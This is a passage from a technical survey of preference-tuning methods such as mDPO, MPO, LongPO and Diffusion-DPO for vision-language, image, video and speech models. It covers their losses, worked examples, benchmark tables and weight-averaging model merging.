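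To compare these methods, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on the same RLAIF-V prompts and chosen answers, varying only the rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of answers with hallucinations on two benchmarks.

| Source of rejected answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 18.4 | 40.6 |
| POVID | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| STIC | 9.4 | 37.5 |
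| SeVa | 9.1 | 39.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 32.3 |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6 | 31.3 |

DropoutNTP matched claim checking and used 571 tokens per pair on one dataset, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V. Every run in this test used chosen answers from RLAIF-V, so the result supports DropoutNTP as a source of rejected answers but doesn't show that a developer can skip checking the chosen ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues suspect that corrupted images worked less well because models rarely see them in training, which makes the resulting answers unrealistically bad.

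### Why DPO can ignore the picture

Wang, Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 multimodal preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image deleted from the data. The second model scored about as well as the first on MMHalBench, or slightly better, so the images had contributed almost nothing to what the first model learned from DPO.

The loss allows this. Let $\Delta(y \mid m)$ be the log-ratio of an answer $y$ given an image $m$, and split it into a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends on the image:

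$$\Delta(y \mid m) = T(y) + V(y, m)$$

The margin in the DPO loss is then

$$\beta\left[T(y_c) - T(y_r)\right] + \beta\left[V(y_c, m) - V(y_r, m)\right]$$

Training can increase this margin without limit through the first bracket alone. If the chosen answers are more cautious or better organized than the rejected ones, the model can learn that style without changing how it uses the image. Such differences in style were probably common in this experiment, because the pairs came from a dataset with answers from 12 different models. Pairs in which one model wrote both answers should have fewer.

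The mDPO method adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Alongside the original image $m$, it uses a less informative image $m'$, made from a random crop of less than 20% of the original. For one pair, the full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r \mid m)\right)\\ &-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(y_c \mid m')\right)\\ &-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c \mid m) - \delta\right)\end{aligned}$$

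The first line is ordinary DPO. In the second line, the answer is the same on both sides, so $T(y_c)$ cancels and only the image-dependent part remains. If training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 with both the full image and the crop, the margin in this line is zero and its loss is still 0.69. The third line is an anchor, with $\delta = 0$ by default. It pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above zero, which works against likelihood displacement.

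Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared mDPO with ordinary DPO using the same data and settings. In the table, the MMHalBench score runs from 0 to 6, and coverage is the percentage of real objects that the model mentions. Higher is better for both. The other two columns show the percentage of answers with hallucinations, so lower is better.

| Model | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench | AMBER hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
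|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| + DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| + mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| + DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| + mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage fell by 8 points with mDPO, so it avoided some errors by mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's coverage rose slightly while its hallucinations fell, which is stronger evidence that it used the image better. More data didn't help DPO on Bunny, and mDPO did better than DPO at every dataset size.

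A crop is still a fairly easy contrast, because the model could lower the second line of the loss by learning to recognize small fragments, without checking whether the answer is true of the full image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) addresses this for pathology, where a model answers questions about microscope slides of tissue. Its Pair-DPO uses a second real slide with the opposite verified finding. Both images are of normal quality, so the model has to tell them apart by their content. This requires reliable image labels, which are easier to obtain for a specific medical finding than for open-ended descriptions of photographs.

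### Mixed preference optimization

Wang, Chen and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning as well as reduce hallucinations. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, when it answered directly, but 56.8 when it reasoned first. The researchers built about 3 million preference pairs from charts, science questions, geometry problems, documents and photographs. About 2.5 million of these came from questions with known solutions, where a correct answer from the model was preferred over an incorrect one. A method called DropoutNTP produced the other 750,000.

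Ordinary DPO on data of this size could make the model repeat itself and stop producing sensible reasoning. Mixed preference optimization (MPO) therefore combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

The weights $w$ set the strength of each term. The generation term is the same per-token imitation loss on the chosen answer that other developers add to DPO. The quality term comes from a method called binary classifier optimization (BCO):

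$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \delta\right) - \log \sigma\left(\delta - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier implicit rewards, so the quality term compares each answer with a general standard instead of with the other answer in its pair. This protects the chosen answer's probability less than it seems to, because the average can fall too. Suppose the log-ratios are −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The implicit rewards are then −0.1 and −0.6. If the moving average has fallen to −0.35, the chosen answer still counts as above average. Its part of the loss is 0.58, lower than the 0.69 at the start of training, although the answer has become less probable. With mDPO's fixed anchor at zero, that part of the loss would be 0.74. In MPO, the chosen answer's probability is protected mainly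 by the generation term.

Experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues support this. They compared DPO and nine other preference losses on M3CoT, a science and commonsense benchmark. DPO and its close variants barely improved answers with reasoning relative to direct answers. Adding the imitation loss improved reasoning with all of these variants.

They also trained InternVL2-8B by SFT on the chosen answers alone. POPE, in the last column, tests whether a model recognizes which objects are present.

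| Model | M3CoT | MathVista | MMVet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answers | 59.3 | 58.3 | 54.2 | 86.9 |
| Original, with reasoning | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| MPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

The M3CoT gain is the largest but the least informative, because the preference data includes questions from that dataset. On MathVista, MPO scored 2.8 points higher than SFT. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the original weakness to a mismatch in SFT, which trains the model to continue correct text, although in use the model has to continue its own. This mismatch can't fully explain the gap between SFT and MPO, since both used the same chosen answers. The rejected answers and the losses that use them must have contributed.

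*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used MPO as the last post-training stage for seven models with roughly 1 to 78 billion parameters. After SFT, the 8B, 38B and 78B models generated answers for about 300,000 preference pairs, and all seven models trained on those pairs. MPO raised every model's average score on seven visual reasoning benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. The smaller models therefore gained from pairs they hadn't generated, though some gained very little.

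### MPO before online reinforcement learning in InternVL3.5

For the next generation, the team kept MPO and added a second stage. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, call the combination Cascade RL:

1. The SFT model trains with MPO on about 200,000 stored pairs.
2. The resulting model trains online with GSPO on about 70,000 prompts, without a reference-model penalty.

The team also used the stored answers to help select the online prompts. It kept questions for which between 20% and 80% of the stored answers were correct, then added prompts from other datasets. Questions in this range are likely to produce a mix of right and wrong answers, which group-based reinforcement learning needs.

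The table gives the average score on seven visual reasoning and mathematics benchmarks after each stage. For the mixture-of-experts models, the second number is how many parameters are active for each token.

| Model | SFT | + MPO | + GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
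| 30B (3B active) | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 241B (28B active) | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

MPO added 2.8 points on average, and GSPO, the online stage, added another 5.1. MPO added more than GSPO only in the 30B model. For the 8B model, the team also ran GSPO directly from the SFT checkpoint and recorded the compute.

| Training after SFT, 8B model | GPU-hours | Average score |
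|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one episode | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two episodes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO for one episode | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that an offline stage before online training can be worth the compute. A second episode of GSPO took 5,500 GPU-hours and added 0.9 points, while 300 GPU-hours of MPO before the first episode added 3.0. The combined run beat the two-episode run on all seven benchmarks. GSPO added 4.0 points after MPO and 3.7 without it, so the gains from the two stages are nearly additive, much like those from DPO and RLVR in Olmo 3.

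The comparison of GPU-hours makes MPO look somewhat more efficient than it is. The 300 GPU-hours are for training on an existing dataset and don't appear to include the sampling that produced it. The InternVL team spread that sampling compute over several models, which a developer training only one model can't do. The combined run learned from the stored pairs as well as the online prompts, so some of its lead may come from the extra data.

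These gains are in reasoning, and the models still produce false descriptions. Wang, Gao and colleagues name HallusionBench, a hallucination test, as a remaining weakness. The largest InternVL3.5 model scored 57.3 on it, below the 59.1 of InternVL3-78B and well below the 65.4 of GLM-4.5V, a competing open model. Better visual reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, but the scores don't show that Cascade RL caused the decline, because the InternVL models differ in much more than their preference training.

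### Which parts of the model DPO changes

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, released in early 2025, used DPO as its last post-training stage, directly after SFT. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an SFT set of about 2 million examples, half text and half multimodal, including video. The DPO stage used only image-text and pure-text pairs and processed each sample once. Alibaba froze the vision encoder during this training, so DPO could change only how the language model used the encoder's output. If the encoder misses a small object, DPO can at best make the model more cautious.

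Ovis2.5, an open model from August 2025, took the opposite approach. *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the whole model, including the vision modules, using DPO with an added likelihood term. The developers sampled several answers to each question from the model's own checkpoint and formed multiple preference pairs from them. They then froze the vision modules and trained only the language model with GRPO to improve its reasoning. Only the DPO stage could therefore adjust the model's perception, but whether it did is unclear without a comparison between frozen and trainable encoders.

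### Questions about long documents

A long PDF presents a different difficulty. The model may answer correctly when it has only the relevant page, then fail when that page is one of a hundred. LongPO, a DPO variant, uses this gap to make pairs. The chosen answer comes from the short context $x_S$ that gave rise to the question, and the rejected answer comes from the full document $x_L$. The loss is

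$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x_L)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x_S)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_L)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x_S)}\right) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is an imitation loss and $\lambda = 0.01$. The trained model works from the whole document, while the reference model gets only the short context, where its probabilities are more reliable. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the log-ratios therefore aren't zero at the start. If the full document makes the chosen answer less probable and the rejected one more probable, the pair begins with a weight above 0.5.

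*How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (Veselka, 2026) compares LongPO with SFT and continued pretraining. The continued pretraining tasks included filling in a missing page and restoring the order of shuffled pages. For LongPO, Veselka trained Qwen3-VL 32B on 36,000 examples with answers from Qwen3-VL 235B. The table gives the results for the 32B model. The visual average covers five benchmark scores, each scaled by the best result on that benchmark. MMLBD-C is Veselka's corrected version of a long-document benchmark.

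| Training | Visual average | MMLBD-C | MMLongBench, 128K | SlideVQA | DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 53.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 61.8 |
| Continued pretraining | 92.9 | 55.9 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 57.5 |
| SFT | 92.5 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| LongPO | 94.6 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 56.0 |

Veselka concludes that LongPO improves on SFT by 2.1 points, using more than twice the compute. Most of that gap exists because SFT finished 1.7 points below the untrained model. LongPO finished only 0.4 points above it, about the size of the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.33). SFT was still the better choice for MMLBD-C, the benchmark closest to Veselka's goal. The runs also differed in their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

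The length of the training documents mattered about as much as the method. When Veselka trained with LongPO on documents of up to 104 pages and then added a stage on documents of up to 336 pages, the visual average fell from 94.6 to 92.4. Most of the benchmarks use shorter contexts, so this doesn't rule out a benefit on very long documents. LongPO is also a poor fit for questions whose evidence is spread across the document, because its chosen answers are based only on the short context.

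### Recipes since late 2025

Alibaba dropped DPO from its next generation of vision-language models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists SFT, distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning for post-training. The distillation used only text, so it could pass on reasoning and writing ability but couldn't directly teach the model to check an image. Reinforcement learning covered visual tasks such as reading text in images and locating objects. A program can check many of these answers, so developers can penalize some visual errors without preference pairs.

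Qwen3-Omni, which also handles audio, followed a similar course. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a light SFT stage, followed by distillation on teacher models' answers, on-policy distillation and then reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL judged the answers to visual tasks that had no simple check. *LoopVL* (2026) reports a shorter recipe that went straight from SFT on 16.8 billion tokens to visual reinforcement learning on about 6 million.

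Offline preference tuning remained in use in 2026 mainly in specialist models and research on new kinds of preference pairs. *RiverONE* (2026) describes a model for scientific calibration tasks whose training ended with SFT and then MPO. The chosen answers in the MPO pairs were more scientifically correct or more closely based on the image than the rejected ones. The developers ran MPO second so that it would refine a model that could already do the task. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) bases the rewards for visual preference tuning on rubrics, and *S2H-DPO* (2026) orders preference pairs from simple to hard.

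Mistral used the DPO loss for Ministral 3, a general-purpose family, but generated the preference pairs online. The Instruct versions, which accept images, went directly from SFT to online DPO. According to *Ministral 3*, a text-based reward model ranked their answers. If it had no access to the images, it could reward a clear and helpful description but couldn't check whether the description matched the image.

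## Models that generate images, video and speech

The models in the previous section take in images but answer in text, so DPO can use the probability of each answer. Most image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step and don't provide that probability. To use DPO on them, researchers had to replace the probabilities in the loss with something a diffusion model does compute. Many speech models generate audio as tokens, so the ordinary loss still works for them.

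### From probabilities to denoising errors

A language model can produce a given token sequence in only one way, but a diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless denoising paths because each step adds a little randomness. The picture's probability is an integral over all these paths, which cannot be computed exactly. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies this as the obstacle to using text DPO on images.

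Diffusion-DPO, a method by Wallace and colleagues, gets around the problem in four steps:

1. It applies DPO to whole denoising paths instead of finished images. A path's probability is a product over its steps, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per step.
2. The loss needs an average over all paths that could have led to each image, and this average sits inside $-\log\sigma$. Because that function is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. The result is an upper bound on the loss, which training can estimate from one random step, scaled up by the number of steps $T$.
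3. It gets the noisy image for that step by adding known noise to the finished image. A variant called D3PO instead takes noisy images from the model's own denoising process, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).
4. Each denoising step follows a normal distribution, so its log-probability is a constant minus a weighted squared error. The log-ratio becomes a difference between two models' errors.

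Let $E_\theta(x)$ be the squared error when the trained model predicts the noise added to image $x$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same error for the reference model. The improvement over the reference is $D(x) = E_{\text{ref}}(x) - E_\theta(x)$, and the loss for a chosen image $x_c$ and a rejected image $x_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta T \omega_t \left[D(x_c) - D(x_r)\right]\right)$$

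where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. $D$ takes the place of the log-ratio in text DPO.

Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both noisy images, while the trained model has 0.48 on the chosen one and 0.55 on the rejected one. The improvements are +0.02 and −0.05, so if $\beta T\omega_t = 10$, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start. Likelihood displacement has a direct counterpart in image models, because errors of 0.55 and 0.62 would give the same loss even though the model had become worse at denoising the chosen image.

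Each update needs only four forward passes, one by each model on each image, plus the backward pass. Training doesn't generate any images, so Diffusion-DPO keeps the main computational advantage of the text version. Its derivation is less exact because, besides the bound, it relies on approximations that *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) spells out, such as treating neighbouring noise levels as equal.

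### The flow-matching form and its weak point

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the model predicts a velocity instead of the noise. In the notation of *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), $x_0$ is the image in compressed form, $x_1$ is random noise, and a point between them is

$$x_t = t\,x_0 + (1-t)\,x_1, \qquad v = x_0 - x_1$$

The velocity $v$ points from the noise to the image. If one value in the image is 0.8 and the corresponding noise value is −0.2, then at $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.05 and the velocity is 1.0. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the path gives 0.8, the original image value.

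For DPO, the only change is to measure the error in the predicted velocity:

$$E_\theta(x_0) = \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - v \rVert^2$$

Alibaba's version for Qwen-Image also replaces $T\omega_t$ with a constant absorbed into β. The rest of the loss is the same.

A squared error has no upper limit, so a model can keep lowering the loss by getting worse at predicting the rejected image. Baidu found this problem when it trained ERNIE-Image on human-labelled pairs. Its remedy, described in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), adds the ordinary training error on both images:

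$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_c E_\theta(x_c) + \lambda_r E_\theta(x_r)$$

The first added term is the counterpart of the likelihood term in text DPO. The second trains the model to reproduce the rejected image, which limits how far DPO raises that image's error. DPO pushes the error up with a strength of β times the pair's weight, and that weight shrinks as the margin grows. The second term pushes the error down with a constant strength $\lambda_r$. If β = 10 and $\lambda_r = 0.5$, the two balance when the weight falls to 0.05, at a margin of about 2.9.

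### Ten technical reports with a similar recipe

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten technical reports on image generation from April 2025 to April 2026, including those for Qwen-Image, Seedream 3.0 and 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image and LongCat-Image. All ten describe the same sequence of pretraining, continued training on better data, SFT and reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the last stage has settled on DPO combined with GRPO. Like most reports in this field, their paper uses "reinforcement learning" loosely, to include offline DPO.

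The agreement is only about the outline, since Wu and colleagues count at least seven variants of GRPO within a year. DenseGRPO, used in Wan-Image, spreads the reward over the denoising steps, while DiffusionNFT, used in FireRed-Image-Edit and JoyAI-Image, works without paired preferences. Their summary links these variants to individual systems but doesn't link DPO to any. It also omits the order in which the two methods are applied and how much data each uses, so it is weak evidence of how much DPO contributes.

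The work on denser rewards also points to a weakness in Diffusion-DPO. Early denoising steps mostly determine the layout of an image, and later ones fill in detail. But a preference label covers the whole image, and the loss applies it at every noise level. If people preferred an image for its composition despite its worse textures, DPO would also train the model towards those textures.

### Qwen-Image

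Alibaba released Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model, in August 2025. After SFT on carefully selected images, its developers ran DPO at what they call relatively large scale, then a small GRPO stage for fine-grained refinement. They used DPO for the larger stage because offline preference learning is easier to scale.

To build the DPO pairs, Alibaba generated several images for each prompt from different random seeds, and people judged them in one of two ways:

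- For prompts with a reference image, annotators compared the generated images with it. If there was a large discrepancy, they marked the worst generated image as rejected, and the reference image served as the chosen one.
- For prompts without a reference image, annotators picked the best and worst generated images, or reported that none was good enough.

Pairs of the second kind probably suit DPO well, as long as the model being trained generated both images. Reference images can contain things the model can't yet produce, but they may also differ from its output in irrelevant ways, such as lighting or image grain.

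GRPO needs several different outcomes and a probability for each step, but a flow-matching model normally turns a given starting noise into one picture without further randomness. Alibaba used Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the velocity to compensate, so that each step follows a normal distribution and its probability can be calculated. GRPO doesn't need Diffusion-DPO's bound because it trains on paths the model itself generated, and the probability of every step along them is known. A reward model scores the finished pictures.

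The table shows the combined effect of DPO and GRPO on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects and their attributes. The maximum score is 1.

| Skill | After SFT | After DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.91 |

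The gains are largest where the SFT model was weakest, but Alibaba didn't test the model between the DPO and GRPO stages. GRPO may account for much of the improvement, since a reward model can also judge whether a cup is to the left of a plate. GenEval doesn't measure how attractive people find a picture, and human-labelled pairs should help most with that.

"Large-scale" probably refers to data, as the report doesn't give the number of pairs, training steps or GPU-hours for either stage. Sampling 16 images in 10 steps each would take 160 model passes for one GRPO prompt, compared with four for a DPO pair, so a GRPO stage with far fewer prompts could still use more compute than the DPO stage. InternVL3.5 also put offline training before online training, and a single episode of its online stage used about 18 times as much compute as the offline stage.

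Qwen-Image uses DPO for broad alignment and then GRPO for refinement. Ministral 3 uses them in the opposite order, with GRPO building its reasoning ability and DPO then repairing its conversational ability. Qwen-Image is only one example, so the other nine systems may divide the work differently.

### Video

The case for DPO is stronger for video because each sample takes more compute and a good judge is harder to build. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, attributes DPO's appeal in this field to the difficulty of training good reward models. It adds that preferences can apply to a whole clip or part of one. Rewards usually cover a whole clip, so reinforcement learning also requires working out which of many denoising steps deserve the credit.

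*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) describes one of the larger collections of video preferences, with 182,000 human-labelled examples from 12 video models. People rated the videos on several dimensions, which matters because a clip can match its prompt and still have unstable motion. The researchers then compared three ways to improve a flow-matching video model:

- Flow-DPO trains on preference pairs.
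- Flow-RWR gives videos with higher rewards more weight in ordinary training.
- Flow-NRG leaves the model unchanged and uses a reward to steer it while it generates.

Like text pairs written by other models, videos from 12 different models may not show the trained model's own faults. The study also used a reward model, which can extend human judgements to new videos, but any mistakes it makes carry over into the training.

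*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) calls DPO the dominant framework for fitting video models to human preferences. Its examples include SkyReels-V2, which went through SFT and then DPO aimed specifically at motion, followed by training for videos of unlimited length and a final polishing stage. Another method, RDPO, avoids human labels by using physics-based rules to build preference pairs from real videos.

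By October 2026, a similar loss was being used in online training. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a model that generates video with sound. Its training method samples groups of clips, scores them on eight objectives for picture, sound and synchronization, and converts each score into a reward between 0 and 1, relative to the rest of the group. The paper says the loss compares the current model with an older version of itself in a "DPO-like manner". Unlike offline DPO, the method uses no stored preference pairs.

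### Correcting speech errors in the Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models have two parts. The Thinker writes a text answer, and the Talker turns it into audio tokens. Because the Talker predicts one token at a time, it can compute an exact probability for each spoken answer, and Alibaba trained it with ordinary DPO.

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO as the second of the Talker's three training stages. The earlier speech data contained wrong transcripts and mispronunciations, and the Talker had learned to make similar errors. For each text, Alibaba ranked generated speech samples by how many words were wrong and how often the pauses didn't match the punctuation. It used the better samples as the chosen answers and the worse ones as the rejected answers. The last stage taught the Talker specific voices.

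The table gives the effect of the DPO stage alone. Word error rate compares a speech recognizer's transcript with the intended text, and lower is better. Similarity measures how close the voice is to a sample recording, and higher is better.

| Test set | Word error rate before | After DPO | Similarity before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70% | 1.42% | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| English | 2.72% | 2.33% | 0.632 | 0.641 |
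| Hard sentences | 7.97% | 6.54% | 0.747 | 0.752 |

DPO reduced errors by about one-sixth without reducing similarity. This is a clean before-and-after comparison, but it provides little evidence about naturalness because word error rate also helped to select the preference pairs. Most of the improvement remained after the final stage, with error rates on hard sentences ranging from 6.43% to 7.25% across the fine-tuned voices, still below the level before DPO.

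For Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba kept DPO as the third of the Talker's four training stages, although the Thinker's post-training relied on distillation and reinforcement learning. Alibaba used preference pairs in several languages to make speech stable in all of them. The finished model had error rates of 1.07% in Chinese and 1.39% in English, but *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives no figures from before DPO, so these rates could equally be due to better data or a better architecture.

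### DPO before reinforcement learning in speech models

Several speech recipes from 2026 follow the same order as Qwen-Image, with DPO before reinforcement learning. They use DPO for qualities that people have to judge and reinforcement learning for those a program can check. For Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model, Alibaba first used DPO on pairs based on human feedback, then GSPO with rule-based rewards. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) also describes a final stage that adapts the model to specific voices.

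*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) starts from Qwen3-TTS and adds DPO, GSPO and OPSD stages, in that order. The first DPO experiment used 150,000 recordings from 30 speakers, and the second used 20,000 from 500 speakers. GSPO also used 20,000 recordings, and OPSD used 2,000.

ZONOS3-Mini, a speech model from November 2026, was trained with DPO and then GRPO on the same 5,089 utterances. DPO targeted speech that stopped too early or never ended, while GRPO targeted word error rate and similarity to the speaker. This order makes sense because a recording that breaks off after two words gives GRPO little information about pronunciation. According to *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated eleven candidates per prompt in both stages and scored them with the same two models that they later used for evaluation. The final scores may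 therefore partly reflect tuning to those models.

ZONOS3-Mini's loss uses the average log-probability per audio token, with β = 0.1. Length-normalized DPO for text usually uses a β of about 5. At β = 5, once the chosen log-ratio exceeds the rejected one by 1.0 per token, the pair's gradient weight is 0.007, so it has little further effect on training. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.48, close to its starting value of 0.5, so the learning rate, the number of steps and a small added likelihood term have to limit how much the model changes.

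Mistral trained Voxtral TTS, released in March 2026, with both forms of DPO because two networks generate its speech. For each 80-millisecond frame, a language model predicts one token for the content, and a small flow-matching network predicts 36 further values for the sound of the voice. Mistral applied ordinary DPO to the content tokens and flow-matching DPO to the other values, then added the two losses with equal weight. The trained and reference models received the same random noise, so that differences in noise didn't affect the comparison between them.

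The flow-matching part sums the errors over all frames. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that dividing by the length of the chosen recording made training unstable. Length normalization in text instead divides each answer's log-probability by that answer's own length, so the finding doesn't contradict the ZONOS3-Mini recipe.

### Likelihood displacement in speech

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) compared preference losses on Qwen3-TTS. It used two training schedules, one with two consecutive phases and one with a single run. The base model had a word error rate of 3.91%. The last column gives the share of chosen recordings that became more probable.

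| Loss | Training | Word error rate | Similarity | Chosen more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Phase 1 | 3.19% | 0.721 | 2.7% |
| DPO | Phase 2 | 4.23% | 0.723 | 47.4% |
| DPO | Direct | 3.30% | 0.713 | 0.8% |
| APO-zero | Phase 1 | 3.39% | 0.727 | 99.0% |
| APO-zero | Phase 2 | 3.38% | 0.725 | 98.8% |
| APO-zero | Direct | 3.31% | 0.722 | 99.9% |

DPO made almost every chosen recording less probable in the first phase and in the direct run, yet it improved word error rate about as much as APO-zero did. This displacement was evidently harmless there, perhaps because the probability went to other good recordings. In the second phase, DPO finished with more errors than the base model, while APO-zero kept its improvement. Displacement may not be the cause, since nearly half of the chosen recordings became more probable in that phase. Even so, APO-zero looks safer for a pipeline with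 several rounds of preference tuning. Both losses slightly reduced similarity from the base model's 0.730, DPO more so than APO-zero.

### DPO leaves the Talker

Alibaba still used DPO in April 2026 to train the Talker in Qwen3.5-Omni. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes multilingual preference pairs based on human annotation, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni relied on automatic error scores.

By September, Alibaba was training Qwen3.8-Omni's Talker in five stages, none of which used DPO. It trained experts for individual languages and combined them through on-policy distillation, which reduced foreign accents. After a short stage on specific voices, it trained the Talker with GSPO, using rewards from a Thinker already tuned to human preferences. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) doesn't compare this recipe with one that includes DPO, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba gained by dropping it.

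## Combining preference tuning with model merging

Model merging combines models by averaging their weights, which requires no further training, unlike the distillation Alibaba used to combine the language experts for Qwen3.8-Omni's speech. Developers of several open models have merged a preference-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint to recover abilities that post-training had damaged. Cohere reversed the order for Command A, merging separately trained experts first and then using preference methods to refine the merged model.

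### Weight averaging and the strength of a DPO update

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ be the weights of $k$ models with the same architecture. Their weighted average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1$$

Researchers often call the merged model a model soup. It is the same size as each of the original models and takes no more compute to run.

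If one model is the SFT checkpoint and the other is the DPO model trained from it, the average becomes

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\left(\theta_{\text{DPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

where λ is the weight on the DPO model. Suppose DPO moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and another from −1.20 to −1.10. With λ = 0.5, the merged values are 0.54 and −1.15, so half of each change remains. With λ = 0.25, they are 0.52 and −1.175.

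For small weight changes, log-probabilities respond roughly linearly, so halving the change roughly halves every log-ratio. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 would become about +1 and −1.5. Training with a larger β has a similar effect. At the optimum of DPO's objective, an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt, so multiplying the log-ratios by λ is equivalent to dividing β by λ. A half-strength mix of a model trained at β = 0.1 therefore approximates one trained at β = 0.2. The approximation is rough because real training stops short of the optimum and networks aren't linear. But a developer can try ten values of λ after a single training run, whereas each new β requires another run.

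Weakening the DPO change through merging improves the trade-off only if the benefit and the damage scale differently. If the full change raises chat scores by 10 points and lowers mathematics scores by 4, and both effects scale linearly, half the change would give +5 and −2, which is the same ratio. The trade-off would improve if half the change instead gave +8 in chat and −1 in mathematics.

### When averaging fails

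Models with different architectures have no matching weights to average. Even with the same architecture, averaging two good models can produce a useless one. For example, one copy of a tiny network that computes $a \times b \times x$ could learn $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, while another learns $a = -2$ and $b = -3$. Both multiply their input by 6, but their average has $a = b = 0$ and always outputs zero.

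Models trained from the same recent checkpoint usually avoid this because their weights are still close together. If the second copy had instead learned $a = 2.2$ and $b = 3.2$, it would multiply its input by 7.04, and the average network would multiply it by 6.51, almost exactly halfway between the two copies.

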